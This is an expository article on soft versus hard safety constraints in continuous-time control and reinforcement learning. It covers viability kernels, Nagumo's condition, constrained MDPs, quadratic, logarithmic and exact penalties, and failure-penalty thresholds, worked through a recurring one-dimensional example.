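# Soft and hard safety constraints in the continuous-time control of learning agents

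## What does it mean to constrain an agent that acts in continuous time?

Safe control is the part of control theory and machine learning that deals with systems that pursue a goal while staying out of certain states. A car should reach its destination without touching the vehicle in front, and a walking robot should cover ground without falling over. The goal and the limit often conflict, and engineers have two basic ways to handle this. A soft constraint penalizes the system for entering the unwanted states. A hard constraint forbids every action that would take the system over the limit, even if the system gives up reward as a result. The choice matters more now that many controllers are agents that learn by trial and error, because they try actions that nobody has checked.

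In continuous time, an agent's state changes at every instant, as a car's position does, rather than in turns, as in chess. A constraint therefore has to hold between the agent's decisions as well as when it makes them.

### The agent, its reward and its limit

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment (for a car, position and speed). The action u is whatever the agent controls, such as the pressure on the brake. The dynamics are the law by which the two together move the state, and the usual form is the one in Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*:

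dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the state's motion when the agent does nothing, and g(x) is how strongly each action pushes the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. At each instant the agent receives a reward r, a number that measures how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

That total usually gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) write it in *Safe Value Functions* as the integral of e^(−t/τ)·r over time, where τ is the time horizon. A reward τ seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 3τ seconds away counts for about 5%.

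Real controllers run on computers and act in small time steps, so the differential equation is an idealisation, but a fair one when the change in the state shrinks in proportion to the time step. In that case, as *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) recounts, the stepwise path converges to the continuous one, and any randomness in the agent's choice of action averages out. However, the discount per step tends to 1 as the step shrinks, and *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) points out that the standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning need it to stay below 1. Theorems about agents that move in steps therefore do not automatically carry over to continuous time, although smooth enough dynamics can restore the convergence guarantee.

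To state a limit, the designer chooses a safety function h(x), a number that is positive when the agent is safe, zero at the limit and negative in violation. The safe set is the set of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. (Some authors flip the sign, so it pays to check before comparing formulas.)

The following example will recur. An agent has position x and sets its own velocity, so dx/dt = u. Its nominal policy, the rule it follows when nothing constrains it, is u = 2 − x, which moves it toward a target at x = 2. But it must keep x ≤ 1, so h = 1 − x. If the agent starts at x = 0 and follows its nominal policy, its path is x = 2 − 2e^(−t). It crosses the limit after about 0.69 seconds, moving at speed 1, and continues toward x = 2.

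A soft constraint leaves every u available to this agent but subtracts a penalty from its reward while x is above 1, for instance λ(x − 1), where the weight λ sets how steeply the penalty grows. A hard constraint forbids every positive u at x = 1, however much reward the agent could get at x = 2. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) places these at the two ends of a scale, with satisfaction "encouraged" at one end, guaranteed at the other, and guaranteed with some probability in between. It adds that real systems often mix the levels, with a hard limit on what the motors may do and a soft one on where the robot may go.

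Soft and hard constraints differ most clearly while the agent is still learning. Soft methods do not change the agent's actions during exploration, according to Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*; they aim for a policy that eventually satisfies the constraint. Hard methods change the action, which requires knowing where it would lead, whereas soft constraints need no explicit model of the agent or its surroundings. This is the main advantage of soft constraints given in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but it means the agent has to learn about danger by encountering it.

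### Why "not yet failed" is different from "safe"

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed v, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most a. It needs v/a seconds and a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, with brakes that can decelerate it at 5 m/s², it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres.

If the car is instead 30 metres from the wall at that speed, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s, even with the brakes full on from the start. During those two seconds the car has not yet failed, but no action available to it can prevent failure. If the designer had used the distance to the wall as the safety function h, h would have stayed positive until impact.

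This is why a rule that only forbids entering a failure state is not enough. The car obeys the rule at every instant until no permitted action remains. Viability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which systems can stay within limits indefinitely, offers a remedy. The viability kernel contains all states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. Massiani and colleagues describe it as the largest safe set, meaning that a path can stay inside it indefinitely but fails within finite time once it leaves. For the car, the kernel consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2a), so a better safety function is the distance minus v²/(2a).

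The kernel depends on what the agent can do as well as on where the danger lies. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from the same speed, so it can no longer avoid the wall from 50 metres away, a position that was previously safe. An agent in a viable state may also be unable to return to where it was. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a toy spaceship that can survive indefinitely in one state but can never return from it to the other survivable states. When the motion is partly random, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) keeps the definition but requires that the agent can avoid failure with probability 1.

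In the recurring example, the kernel and the safe set coincide because the agent sets its velocity directly and can stop instantly at x = 1. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it also makes hard constraints look better than they would in most physical systems, which cannot stop instantly.

### Nagumo's condition at the boundary

A safe course exists from every state in the kernel, but a particular policy may not follow one. The useful property for judging a policy is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a policy if every path that starts in the set stays in it. Ames and colleagues define a system as safe with respect to a set when the set is forward invariant.

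Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every path forever, but Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that checking the boundary is enough. A closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at every point of its boundary, the agent's velocity points into the set or along the boundary. In terms of the safety function, dh/dt must be at least zero wherever h = 0. The argument is fairly intuitive, since a continuous path can leave the set only by crossing its boundary. Several mathematicians rediscovered the result in later decades.

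In the recurring example, h = 1 − x, so dh/dt = −u. Under the nominal command u = 2 − x, this rate is −1 at the boundary x = 1, so the command correctly fails the test. Under the command u = 1 − x, the rate at the boundary is 0, so the command passes, and the agent approaches x = 1 without crossing it.

The theorem holds only if each starting point leads to only one path and the slope of h is not zero at the boundary. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, show why the slope matters with the function h = x³ and an agent that moves steadily to the left, dx/dt = −1. The safe set is x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the rate dh/dt is −3x² = 0, so the agent passes the test, but it then leaves the set. The function h = x describes the same set but gives a rate of −1, which fails the test, so whether the test catches the problem can depend on the formula chosen for h.

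The condition also places no restriction on the agent inside the boundary. An agent may head for the boundary at full speed as long as it turns at the last instant, which is a poor rule for a machine with noisy sensors. Control barrier functions, which come later, extend the condition inward by limiting how fast h can fall, in proportion to the margin left.

### Two clocks

So far the policy has been fixed while the state changed, but a learning agent's policy changes too. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) distinguishes "environment time", in which the agent moves through its states, from "gradient time", in which training adjusts the policy. Each step in gradient time replaces the whole path that the agent follows in environment time.

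A constraint may hold for the finished policy but fail during training. Suppose the recurring agent starts every episode (one run from start to finish) at x = 0 and follows the policy u = θ − x, where θ is a number that training can change. The agent then moves toward x = θ. If training gradually lowers θ from 2 to 1, the finished policy respects the limit, but the agent exceeded it in every earlier episode that ran long enough. Such violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but they are not acceptable on a road.

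If θ remains at 2 and a device cancels any outward motion at x = 1, the agent stays within the limit from the first episode, but its policy has learned nothing about safety. Without the device, the agent crosses the limit after 0.69 seconds, as before.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) divides existing algorithms into those that aim for safety only once training has converged and those that also try to guarantee it during training. A common family of the first kind adjusts a penalty weight during training and can violate the constraint before reaching a policy that satisfies it.

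*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents a method meant to yield a safe policy whenever training is stopped. Their follow-up, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), applies forward invariance to the training process. The "state" is the policy's parameter θ, and the "safe set" is the set of parameters whose expected costs stay under a threshold. Each update is the step closest to the ordinary learning step that still meets a condition designed to keep θ in that set. Because the algorithm estimates the costs from a finite number of episodes, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. The paper states that "safety" here is a property of θ. An agent can therefore have a safe policy by this definition throughout training and still exceed the limit in a given episode, because the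 threshold applies to an average.

### Three promises under one name

How much an average is worth depends on which promise the designer meant to make. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, distinguish three that often go by the same name:

- No violation ever: h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at all times, on every path.
- Violation with bounded probability, or a chance constraint: the agent stays in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.
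- A bounded expected total cost: violations incur a cost, and the discounted sum of those costs, averaged over runs, stays below a budget d. A decision problem with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

The CMDP is the most popular of these in reinforcement learning, largely because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and the same algorithms can handle both. However, an agent can satisfy a CMDP constraint while remaining in violation forever. Suppose the recurring agent incurs a cost of 1 per second while x is above 1, with a horizon τ of 1 second. Under its nominal policy, it crosses x = 1 at 0.69 seconds and settles permanently at x = 2, for a total discounted cost of exactly 0.5. A budget of d = 0.5 therefore accepts the nominal policy unchanged. This fits Guerrier and colleagues' classification of CMDP methods with upper bounds on violation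 as soft constraints, despite the name.

The first two promises coincide in this example because, without chance, the agent either crosses or does not. They differ once there is noise. If random jolts of constant size act on the state at every instant and the agent's actions have limited strength, no policy can rule out a crossing, and the most anyone can promise is a bound on its probability. Exploration also adds such noise. In the model of Tiwari and colleagues, random actions shake the state during training even where the environment is perfectly predictable.

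A constraint on expected cost can still bound the probability that a run is ever unsafe, if the budget is tight enough. By Boole's inequality, this probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps in the run. So an agent that averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run violates the limit in at most 1% of runs. A looser budget gives a much weaker guarantee. If runs last 100 steps and average one unsafe step each, every run may contain a violation, or one run in a hundred may be unsafe throughout.

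Meeting the chance constraint does not guarantee meeting the cumulative one either. Suppose a policy leaves the safe set in one run out of 200 and stays outside it for all 100 steps of that run. It meets the 1% chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the budget of 0.01. The cumulative constraint therefore excludes some policies that the chance constraint allows, which is why Wachi and colleagues call it a conservative approximation.

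Discounting then loosens the bound again, because it gives later violations less weight. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) quantify this effect in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With a discount of 0.99 per step over 100 steps, their formula turns a nominal 1% limit on the probability of violation into about 1.7%. They still trained a humanoid robot and a drone with a discounted cumulative cost, because the chance constraint tended to stall learning. This was probably because the constraint gives the agent only one signal per episode, indicating whether the episode was safe.

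## How does a penalty change the path the agent takes?

A penalty changes what the agent optimises, so its effect on the path depends on how the agent optimises. The simplest case is a reactive agent, which uses only its current position and moves in the direction that increases reward minus penalty.

In the recurring example, the nominal command u = 2 − x is what such an agent does when its reward is −½(x − 2)², because the slope of that reward is 2 − x. Suppose the designer subtracts the quadratic penalty ½λ·max(0, x − 1)², which is zero inside the safe set and grows with the square of the violation. The command becomes:

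u = (2 − x) − λ·max(0, x − 1)

The penalty changes the path only after the agent crosses the limit at x = 1. The agent reaches the limit after 0.69 seconds, at speed 1, however large λ is. Beyond it, the penalty pushes against the pull of the target, and the agent comes to rest where the two are equal, at x = 1 + 1/(1 + λ). That is 1.5 for λ = 1, 1.1 for λ = 9 and 1.01 for λ = 99.

The violation shrinks but never vanishes, because the quadratic penalty has no slope at the limit itself. At x = 1 the target pulls with strength 1 and the penalty does not push at all, so the agent has to go some way over the limit before the two balance. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the general result: the minimum of a quadratically penalised objective generally differs from the constrained solution at every finite weight, and approaches it only as the weight goes to infinity.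 (Penalties with a kink at the limit can avoid this, as the next section explains.)

A small weight may also fail to restrain the agent at all. The chapter gives the example of minimising −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1. The gain from moving outward and the penalty both grow with the square of the distance, but for any weight below 10 the gain grows faster. The penalised problem then has no minimum, although the constrained problem has a solution.

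### Stiffness and the time step

A larger weight reduces the leftover violation, but it also makes the system stiff, which means that some of its motions are much faster than the ones engineers care about. Once the recurring agent has crossed the limit, its distance from the resting point decays at the rate 1 + λ. With λ = 99, this decay takes about a hundredth of a second, while the approach to the limit takes most of a second.

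A digital controller holds each action for a time step Δt. Each step multiplies the agent's distance from the resting point by 1 − (1 + λ)Δt, so the agent settles only if Δt is less than 2/(1 + λ). The step must be shorter than 0.2 seconds for λ = 9 and 0.02 seconds for λ = 99.

If the designer uses λ = 99 with a step of 0.1 seconds anyway, an agent at x = 1 moves to 1.1 in one step. The command there is −9, so the next step takes the agent back to x = 0.2, and it then moves toward the limit again. It never settles, and its violation of 0.1 is ten times what the resting-point formula predicts.

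Physics simulators face the same problem. Two solid bodies must not overlap, so the gap between them acts as a safety function. Some simulators treat this requirement as a soft constraint, letting the bodies overlap slightly while a stiff spring pushes them apart. *Ostrich* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) compared three simulators on recordings of a 106 kg wheeled robot driving over a wooden pallet. The one with penalty springs diverged at time steps above 0.5 milliseconds. MuJoCo, which has a more refined soft contact model, stayed accurate up to 2 milliseconds. The paper's own simulator, which enforces contact as a hard constraint, stayed accurate up to 100 milliseconds. At these limits, six seconds of driving took 12,000, 3,000 and 60 steps respectively.

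Part of this gap comes from how the two methods compute each step, rather than from the choice between soft and hard constraints. The spring simulator computes each force from the current state, whereas *Ostrich* solves for a state at the end of the step that already satisfies the contact conditions. The recurring agent could do something similar by choosing the action whose penalty balances at the end of the step, and it would then settle at any step size. But it would need a model of where its action will lead, which soft constraints were supposed to make unnecessary. Each of *Ostrich*'s steps also takes more computation, so its advantage shrinks when small steps are not a bottleneck.

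Stiffness matters even more when an agent learns by differentiating through a simulator, calculating how a small change in its actions would change the outcome. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, trace errors in these gradients to the numerical integration of stiff equations. The errors grow with the stiffness, the speed of impact and the step size. Softer contact gives better gradients but a less realistic simulation. To reduce the errors, they shorten the steps only while bodies are touching. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) argues that the extra steps require more computation and lengthen the chain of calculations, which can make the gradients vanish or explode.

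Kučera and Zimmermann also tested how such errors affect control. In 25 trials, an optimiser had to find wheel commands that drove the robot past a box and stopped it at a target. It succeeded in all 25 with the hard-contact simulator, in four with MuJoCo's differentiable version and in two with penalty springs.

### Logarithmic barriers

A quadratic penalty acts only after the agent has crossed the limit. A logarithmic barrier acts before, by subtracting −μ·ln(h) from the reward, where μ is a small positive weight. This term grows without bound as the safety function h falls to zero. In the recurring example h = 1 − x, and the command becomes:

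u = (2 − x) − μ/(1 − x)

The agent now stops short of the limit, by about 0.092 for μ = 0.1 and 0.0099 for μ = 0.01. If it starts inside the safe set and moves in continuous time, it never crosses, because the push would exceed any finite pull before the agent reached the limit. So a term in the objective can keep this agent safe, though the agent leaves a small strip of safe space unused.

The barrier does not remove stiffness, though. Near its resting point, the agent with μ = 0.01 settles at a rate of about 103, compared with 100 for the quadratic penalty with λ = 99, so the two need almost equally short time steps. The barrier agent stops about 0.01 inside the limit, while the agent with the quadratic penalty stops about 0.01 outside it.

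Steps that are too long cause worse problems with the barrier. With μ = 0.01 and a step of 0.1 seconds, an agent starting from x = 0 reaches x = 0.925 after six steps, and the seventh carries it to 1.019. The logarithm of 1 − x is undefined there, but a computer will still evaluate μ/(1 − x), which is now negative. The barrier therefore pushes the agent outward. The next step takes it to 1.17, and the continued push makes it settle slightly beyond the target at x = 2.

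### What relaxation changes

A relaxed barrier fixes this by replacing the logarithm with a gentler curve close to the limit. The designer picks a threshold δ, keeps −ln(h) where h is above δ, and below it continues with a parabola that has the same value, slope and curvature at the join. The parabola is defined for every h, including negative ones, and its push always points inward. When the agent in the last example lands at x = 1.019, a relaxed barrier with δ = 0.01 gives u = −2.9 and sends it back into the safe set. (It will still bounce, because the step is still too long.)

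*Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (Feller and Ebenbauer, 2015) studies relaxed barriers in controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead and carry out only the first action. With an ordinary barrier, a disturbance or a faulty sensor reading can put the state outside the set where the objective is defined. The planning problem then has no solution, and the controller fails. With a relaxed barrier, the problem always has a solution. For linear systems without disturbances, the paper proves that suitable designs bring the state to its target from any starting point.

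However, the agent can now cross the limit. At h = 0 the relaxed barrier pushes back with a finite force of 2μ/δ. In the recurring example, the target pulls with a force of 1 at the limit, so the agent stops inside the safe set only if δ is less than 2μ. With μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, it stops 0.0099 inside, as before. If δ is raised to 0.1, it comes to rest at x = 1.4, because below the threshold the barrier is a quadratic penalty of weight μ/δ² = 1 that starts slightly before the limit.

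Feller and Ebenbauer show how to bound the largest violation in advance, given the starting state and δ. For any tolerance, and any closed and bounded set of starting states strictly inside the region where the unrelaxed problem is solvable, a small enough δ keeps violations within that tolerance. They acknowledge that this δ may have to be very small, which brings the stiffness back. Designers can also give each constraint its own δ, for instance a very small one for a motor's limits and a larger one for a preferred temperature range.

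Learning adds another reason to relax the barrier. Many learning agents use an actor-critic design, in which one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their long-run cost. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) points out that a barrier changes so abruptly near the limit that costs sampled at discrete moments jump from one step to the next, and these jumps can make the weights of both networks diverge. The paper relaxes the barrier and also builds its slope into the actor, so the policy includes a force that repels the agent from the limit from the start, instead of having to learn one.

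### An agent that plans ahead

All the agents in the recurring example so far have been reactive, and under the quadratic penalty they hit the limit at full speed. An agent that plans behaves differently under the same penalty. Suppose it chooses its whole path to minimise the integral over time of:

½u² + ½(x − 2)² + ½λ·max(0, x − 1)²

The first term increases with speed. The other two are the negative reward and the penalty from before, and their sum is the position cost q(x). The agent comes to rest where q is lowest, again at x = 1 + 1/(1 + λ). Even at rest, it accumulates a cost of c = λ/(2(1 + λ)) per second, so its total cost over an unlimited time is infinite. Counting only the cost in excess of c avoids this problem.

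Let V(x) be the lowest total excess cost the agent can achieve from position x. Over a short time dt it pays (½u² + q(x) − c)dt, while its remaining cost changes by V′(x)·u·dt. Under the best action these two sum to zero, and under any other action they sum to more than zero. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

0 = minimum over u of [ ½u² + q(x) − c + V′(x)·u ]

The bracket is smallest at u = −V′(x). Substituting this into the equation gives ½u² = q(x) − c, so the agent's speed at any point is √(2(q(x) − c)). The agent moves fast where q(x) is far above its value at the resting point and slows down as the difference shrinks. At x = 1, q(x) is ½, so the difference is 1/(2(1 + λ)) and the speed is 1/√(1 + λ).

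Without a penalty, the planning agent follows the nominal path exactly. With one, it slows down well before the limit:

| Penalty weight λ | Resting point | Speed at x = 1 | Time of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 s |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 s |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 1.05 s |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.22 s |

The reactive agent has the same resting points, but in every row it crosses at speed 1 after 0.69 seconds. As λ goes to infinity, the planning agent's path approaches the best path under a hard constraint, which reaches x = 1 after 1.32 seconds at zero speed.

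Planning also makes the motion less stiff. Beyond the limit, the planning agent approaches its resting point at the rate √(1 + λ) instead of 1 + λ, because the term ½u² discourages sudden movements. For λ = 99, the rate is 10 instead of 100, and a time step of up to 0.2 seconds works.

### How a future penalty reaches the present action

It may seem odd that the agent slows down in a region where the penalty is zero. Pontryagin's principle, the other main tool of optimal control, shows how this happens. It introduces a costate p, which measures how much the remaining cost would rise if x were slightly larger. Along the best path p equals V′(x). The costate enters a function called the Hamiltonian:

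H = ½u² + q(x) + p·u

The principle sets two conditions. At each instant the action must minimise H, and the costate must change at the rate dp/dt = −∂H/∂x. The penalty sits inside q(x), which does not contain u, so it has no influence on the first condition, which gives simply u = −p. It does appear in the second:

dp/dt = (2 − x) − λ·max(0, x − 1)

Before the agent reaches the limit, the penalty term is zero in this equation too. But the costate is fixed by its value at the end of the path, not at the start. It tends to zero as the agent comes to rest, and adding up its changes backward from there gives:

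u(t) = ∫ from t to ∞ of [ (2 − x(s)) − λ·max(0, x(s) − 1) ] ds

The expression in brackets is the reactive agent's command, so the reactive agent responds to the current balance of pull and push, while the planning agent responds to the sum of that balance over the rest of its path. With λ = 99, the planning agent starts from x = 0 at speed 1.73 instead of 2, even though it incurs no penalty for the first 1.22 seconds.

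How early the penalty affects the agent's path depends on how heavily the agent discounts future costs. If it discounts them with a time horizon τ, the balance at a later time s is weighted by e^(−(s−t)/τ). For λ = 99 and no discounting, the penalty cuts the speed at x = 1 to 10% of what it would otherwise be. With a horizon of 1 second it cuts the speed to 15%, and with a horizon of 0.1 seconds only to 62%. For very short horizons, the planning agent takes the same path as the reactive one, only more slowly. Shortening the horizon to make learning easier therefore also makes the agent less cautious, even if the penalty weight stays the same.

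A learning agent has to estimate the costate, or the cost-to-go from which the costate is derived, from experience. If the agent has never entered the penalised region, its estimate doesn't include the penalty, and it will cross the limit at full speed, just as the nominal policy does. The critic usually learns the cost-to-go, but in *Robust Learning-Based Predictive Control for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) it learns the costate directly, and logarithmic barriers replace the limits on the state.

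### Choosing the right action with the wrong model

A penalty on the state acts only through the costate, and this has a use outside safety. In *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, Malikopoulos (2026) considers a designer who has only an approximate model of a system and wants actions that are optimal for the real one. The objective penalizes the squared difference between the model's state and the measured state. This penalty does not contain the action, so it drops out of the pointwise choice of action and affects that choice only through the costate.

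Kounatidis and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Optimal Control and Hamiltonian-Gradient Learning for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, extend the result to systems with safety limits. They still penalize the mismatch between model and reality, but they treat safety as a hard constraint with its own multiplier. If the constraint does not contain the action (a minimum distance, for example, depends only on positions), they differentiate it with respect to time until the action appears. The constraint then directly affects the choice of action at each moment, which a penalty on the state never does.

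The model and the real system provably share an optimal action when their Hamiltonians respond in the same way to a change in the action, even if the model is wrong in other respects. This is still quite demanding, because the paper's conditions for checking it include equal states, costates and multipliers. The costate depends on the whole future path, and the mismatch penalty also changes it. Adding the penalty therefore does not ensure that the two Hamiltonians will respond in the same way.

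The paper's first experiment used two small wheeled robots. The rear one aimed for 0.6 m/s but had to stay at least 1 metre behind a robot moving at 0.1 m/s, and its controller used a model with the wrong responsiveness and delay. The commands computed from this model agreed with those computed from the true parameters. This agreement is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because the experiment restricted commands to between 0.1 and 0.4. By the paper's formulas, both controllers' commands would exceed 0.4 for almost all of the approach before the distance limit takes effect and fall below 0.1 afterwards, so the restriction alone would make them agree.

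The second experiment tested learning. For a system with one state variable and linear dynamics, the best action depends on the costate multiplied by the action's effect on the state. The method estimates this product from measurements while the robot drives, without identifying the dynamics separately. The robot learned to hold 0.6 m/s and then to stand still, and its policy coefficients converged to the optimal ones in both cases. This experiment had no safety constraint, and Kounatidis and Malikopoulos leave learning with an active limit to future work.

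## How large must a penalty be to guarantee safety?

A penalty with a kink at the limit can avoid the violation that a quadratic penalty leaves at every finite weight. Suppose the designer of the recurring example subtracts λ·max(0, x − 1) from the reward, so that the penalty grows in proportion to the violation. A constant push of strength λ then acts on the agent once x exceeds 1:

u = 2 − x for x ≤ 1

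u = (2 − x) − λ for x > 1

If λ is below 1, the push is weaker than the target's pull at the limit, so the agent crosses it and comes to rest at x = 2 − λ. If λ is above 1, the push is stronger than the pull everywhere beyond the limit, so the agent stays at x = 1, though it still arrives there at full speed. In continuous time, its path is the same for λ = 2 and λ = 200.

A digital controller cannot stay exactly at the kink. With λ = 2 and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the agent ends up alternating between about 0.95 and 1.05. Its overshoot never exceeds the time step, however large λ is, but a larger λ pushes the agent further back. With λ = 99, the first correction moves it from x = 1.04 to x = −8.8.

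### Exact penalties

A penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same optimal solutions as the constrained one for every weight above some finite threshold. The threshold is usually the constraint's Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, which measures how fast the best achievable reward rises as the designer relaxes the constraint. In the recurring example, the multiplier is 1, the slope of the reward at x = 1. The next section covers algorithms that search for the multiplier during training.

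The agent's cost is ½(x − 2)², which equals ½ at the limit, x = 1. Adding 1·(x − 1) gives ½(x − 1)² + ½, which is never below ½. Beyond the limit, any λ above 1 makes the cost higher still. Inside the limit, the added term is negative or zero, so the cost without it is also at least ½. The best position is therefore x = 1. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves the general version for several constraints, each with a weight above its own multiplier.

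That proof requires the inequality to hold everywhere, including far from the limit. Suppose there were a second target at x = 5, where the agent would earn 8 more per second than at the limit. The penalty there is 4λ per second, so λ would have to exceed 2. With λ = 1.5, a reactive agent would still stop at x = 1, because the second target has no effect there, but an agent that plans ahead would cross the limit to reach it.

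Without the second target, any λ of at least 1 also makes the planning agent follow the path that would be best under a hard constraint. No finite weight on the quadratic penalty achieved this.

Exact penalties are also useful in practice because they still give an answer when the constraint cannot be met. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one in a building controller that plans a short way ahead. Whenever some plan meets the comfort limits, the controller finds the same plan it would under a hard constraint. When no plan does, it balances the violation against the other terms in its objective, and as the penalty weight grows, its plan approaches the one with the least violation.

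The kink is a disadvantage because many optimisation methods rely on smooth slopes. *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (Dolgopolik, 2020) notes that exact penalties that do not use derivatives of the objective or constraints are inherently non-smooth.

### When a brief violation is too cheap

The limit applies at every moment of a path, so each moment has its own multiplier. If the penalty adds up the violation over the path, its weight must be at least as large as the largest multiplier, as *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states for control in discrete steps. For the planning agent, the multiplier is 0 before the agent reaches the limit and 1 afterwards, so a weight of 1 is enough.

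In continuous time there may be no largest value. Suppose a cart's action u sets its acceleration. The cart leaves x = 0 at speed 1 and must return one second later at speed 1 in the opposite direction, while minimising its effort, the integral of ½u². With no limit on x, it would turn around at x = 0.25. If the limit is x ≤ 0.2, the best safe path touches the limit only at the halfway instant.

If the cart instead overshoots the limit by a small distance ε, it saves about 9.6ε of effort. It stays beyond the limit for only about 3.2√ε seconds, so the violation added up over time is about 2.1ε^1.5. For ε = 0.0001, the effort saved outweighs the penalty unless the weight λ exceeds about 460. For ε = 0.000001, λ has to exceed about 4,600. For any λ, a small enough overshoot saves more effort than it adds in penalty.

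The designer can fix this by penalizing the worst violation on the path, regardless of how long it lasts. The penalty for the overshoot is then λε, and any λ above 9.6 keeps the cart within its limit.

Dolgopolik proves that a large enough penalty guarantees safety for linear systems with convex constraints, under mild conditions on the cost, if Slater's condition holds. This condition requires some permitted path to stay strictly inside the limits throughout, including at the start and the end. The proof blends a violating path with this strictly safe one. Because the system is linear and the constraints are convex, the blend is a possible path, and shifting it towards the safe one reduces the worst violation at some minimum rate. The other costs can rise only at a bounded rate, so with a large enough penalty weight, the shift always lowers the total cost.

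Penalising the integrated violation requires stronger assumptions for exactness. Dolgopolik proves exactness when the costs are also convex and the multiplier is a bounded function of time. The cart's multiplier is instead an impulse at the instant when the cart touches the limit. When every multiplier is an impulse, no finite weight on the integrated violation makes the penalty exact.

Without Slater's condition, even a penalty on the worst violation can fail to guarantee safety. In one of Dolgopolik's counterexamples, the agent starts exactly at its limit and can only stay still or move outward. Moving at speed u earns a reward of u² per second, up to a total of 1. If the agent moves at speed 100 for 0.0001 seconds, it earns 1 and travels 0.01 beyond the limit. At λ = 99 the penalty is 0.99, so the agent still does better than by staying still, which earns nothing. At a higher λ, it can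 earn the same reward with a smaller violation by moving faster for less time. Dolgopolik concedes that the rewards in such counterexamples are unrealistic, since few designers would reward violent action for its own sake.

For nonlinear systems, which include most robots, the guarantee is weaker. Under suitable conditions, a large enough weight makes the best safe path better than all nearby paths, but a very different, unsafe path may still score higher, as with the second target at x = 5. Dolgopolik also gives conditions that rule this out, but finds no easy way to check them.

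### A one-off penalty for failure

In reinforcement learning, a run often ends when the agent fails, and the designer subtracts a fixed penalty p at that moment. Massiani and colleagues worked out how large p has to be. The difficulty is that failure may come some time after it has become unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop, and the agent discounts the penalty over that delay.

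A state is doomed if it lies outside the viability kernel. Let R be the highest reward per second in any doomed state, and T the longest time an agent can spend in doomed states before failing. Let V be the best discounted total reward that a safe policy can achieve from a given state, and let inf V be its lowest value in the kernel.

An agent in a doomed state can collect at most R per second for at most T seconds. It then pays p, and discounting reduces this to no less than p·e^(−T/τ). The value of a doomed state is therefore at most:

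Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − p·e^(−T/τ)

If this is less than inf V, every doomed state is worse than every state in the kernel. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [Rτ − inf V]·e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Above p*, leaving the kernel never pays. Given any policy that leaves it, one can build a better policy that behaves identically until just before the exit and then switches to a safe course. Safe policies never pay the penalty, so the penalty does not affect how they rank against each other. The optimal policy is therefore also the best of the safe ones, and raising p further does not change it. (With some extra smoothness, the resulting value function can also serve as a control barrier function.)

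The exponential term makes the threshold very sensitive to how far ahead the agent looks. For R = 1 and inf V = 0, the formula gives:

| Time horizon τ | p* if failure takes up to 5 s | p* if failure takes up to 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 s | 147 | 11 |
| 0.5 s | 11,013 | 74 |

An agent that did not discount would need a penalty of only 5 in the first column, which is the most it could earn before failing. Short-sighted agents need huge penalties because they give little weight to a loss many horizons away. The second column suggests a remedy that Massiani and colleagues also recommend, which is to penalise the earliest sign of failure. If the designer could penalise the agent as soon as it left the kernel, T would be 0 and any positive penalty would be enough when inf V = 0, but this requires knowing where the kernel ends.

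A longer horizon does not always lower the penalty needed for safety. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. It can instead fall off the near end, which takes one second and earns it 1 per second. The threshold penalty is about 59 for a horizon of 0.2 seconds and about 4.2 for 1.5 seconds, but it rises to 5.4 for 10 seconds because an agent with a longer horizon gives more weight to the losses it would avoid by falling.

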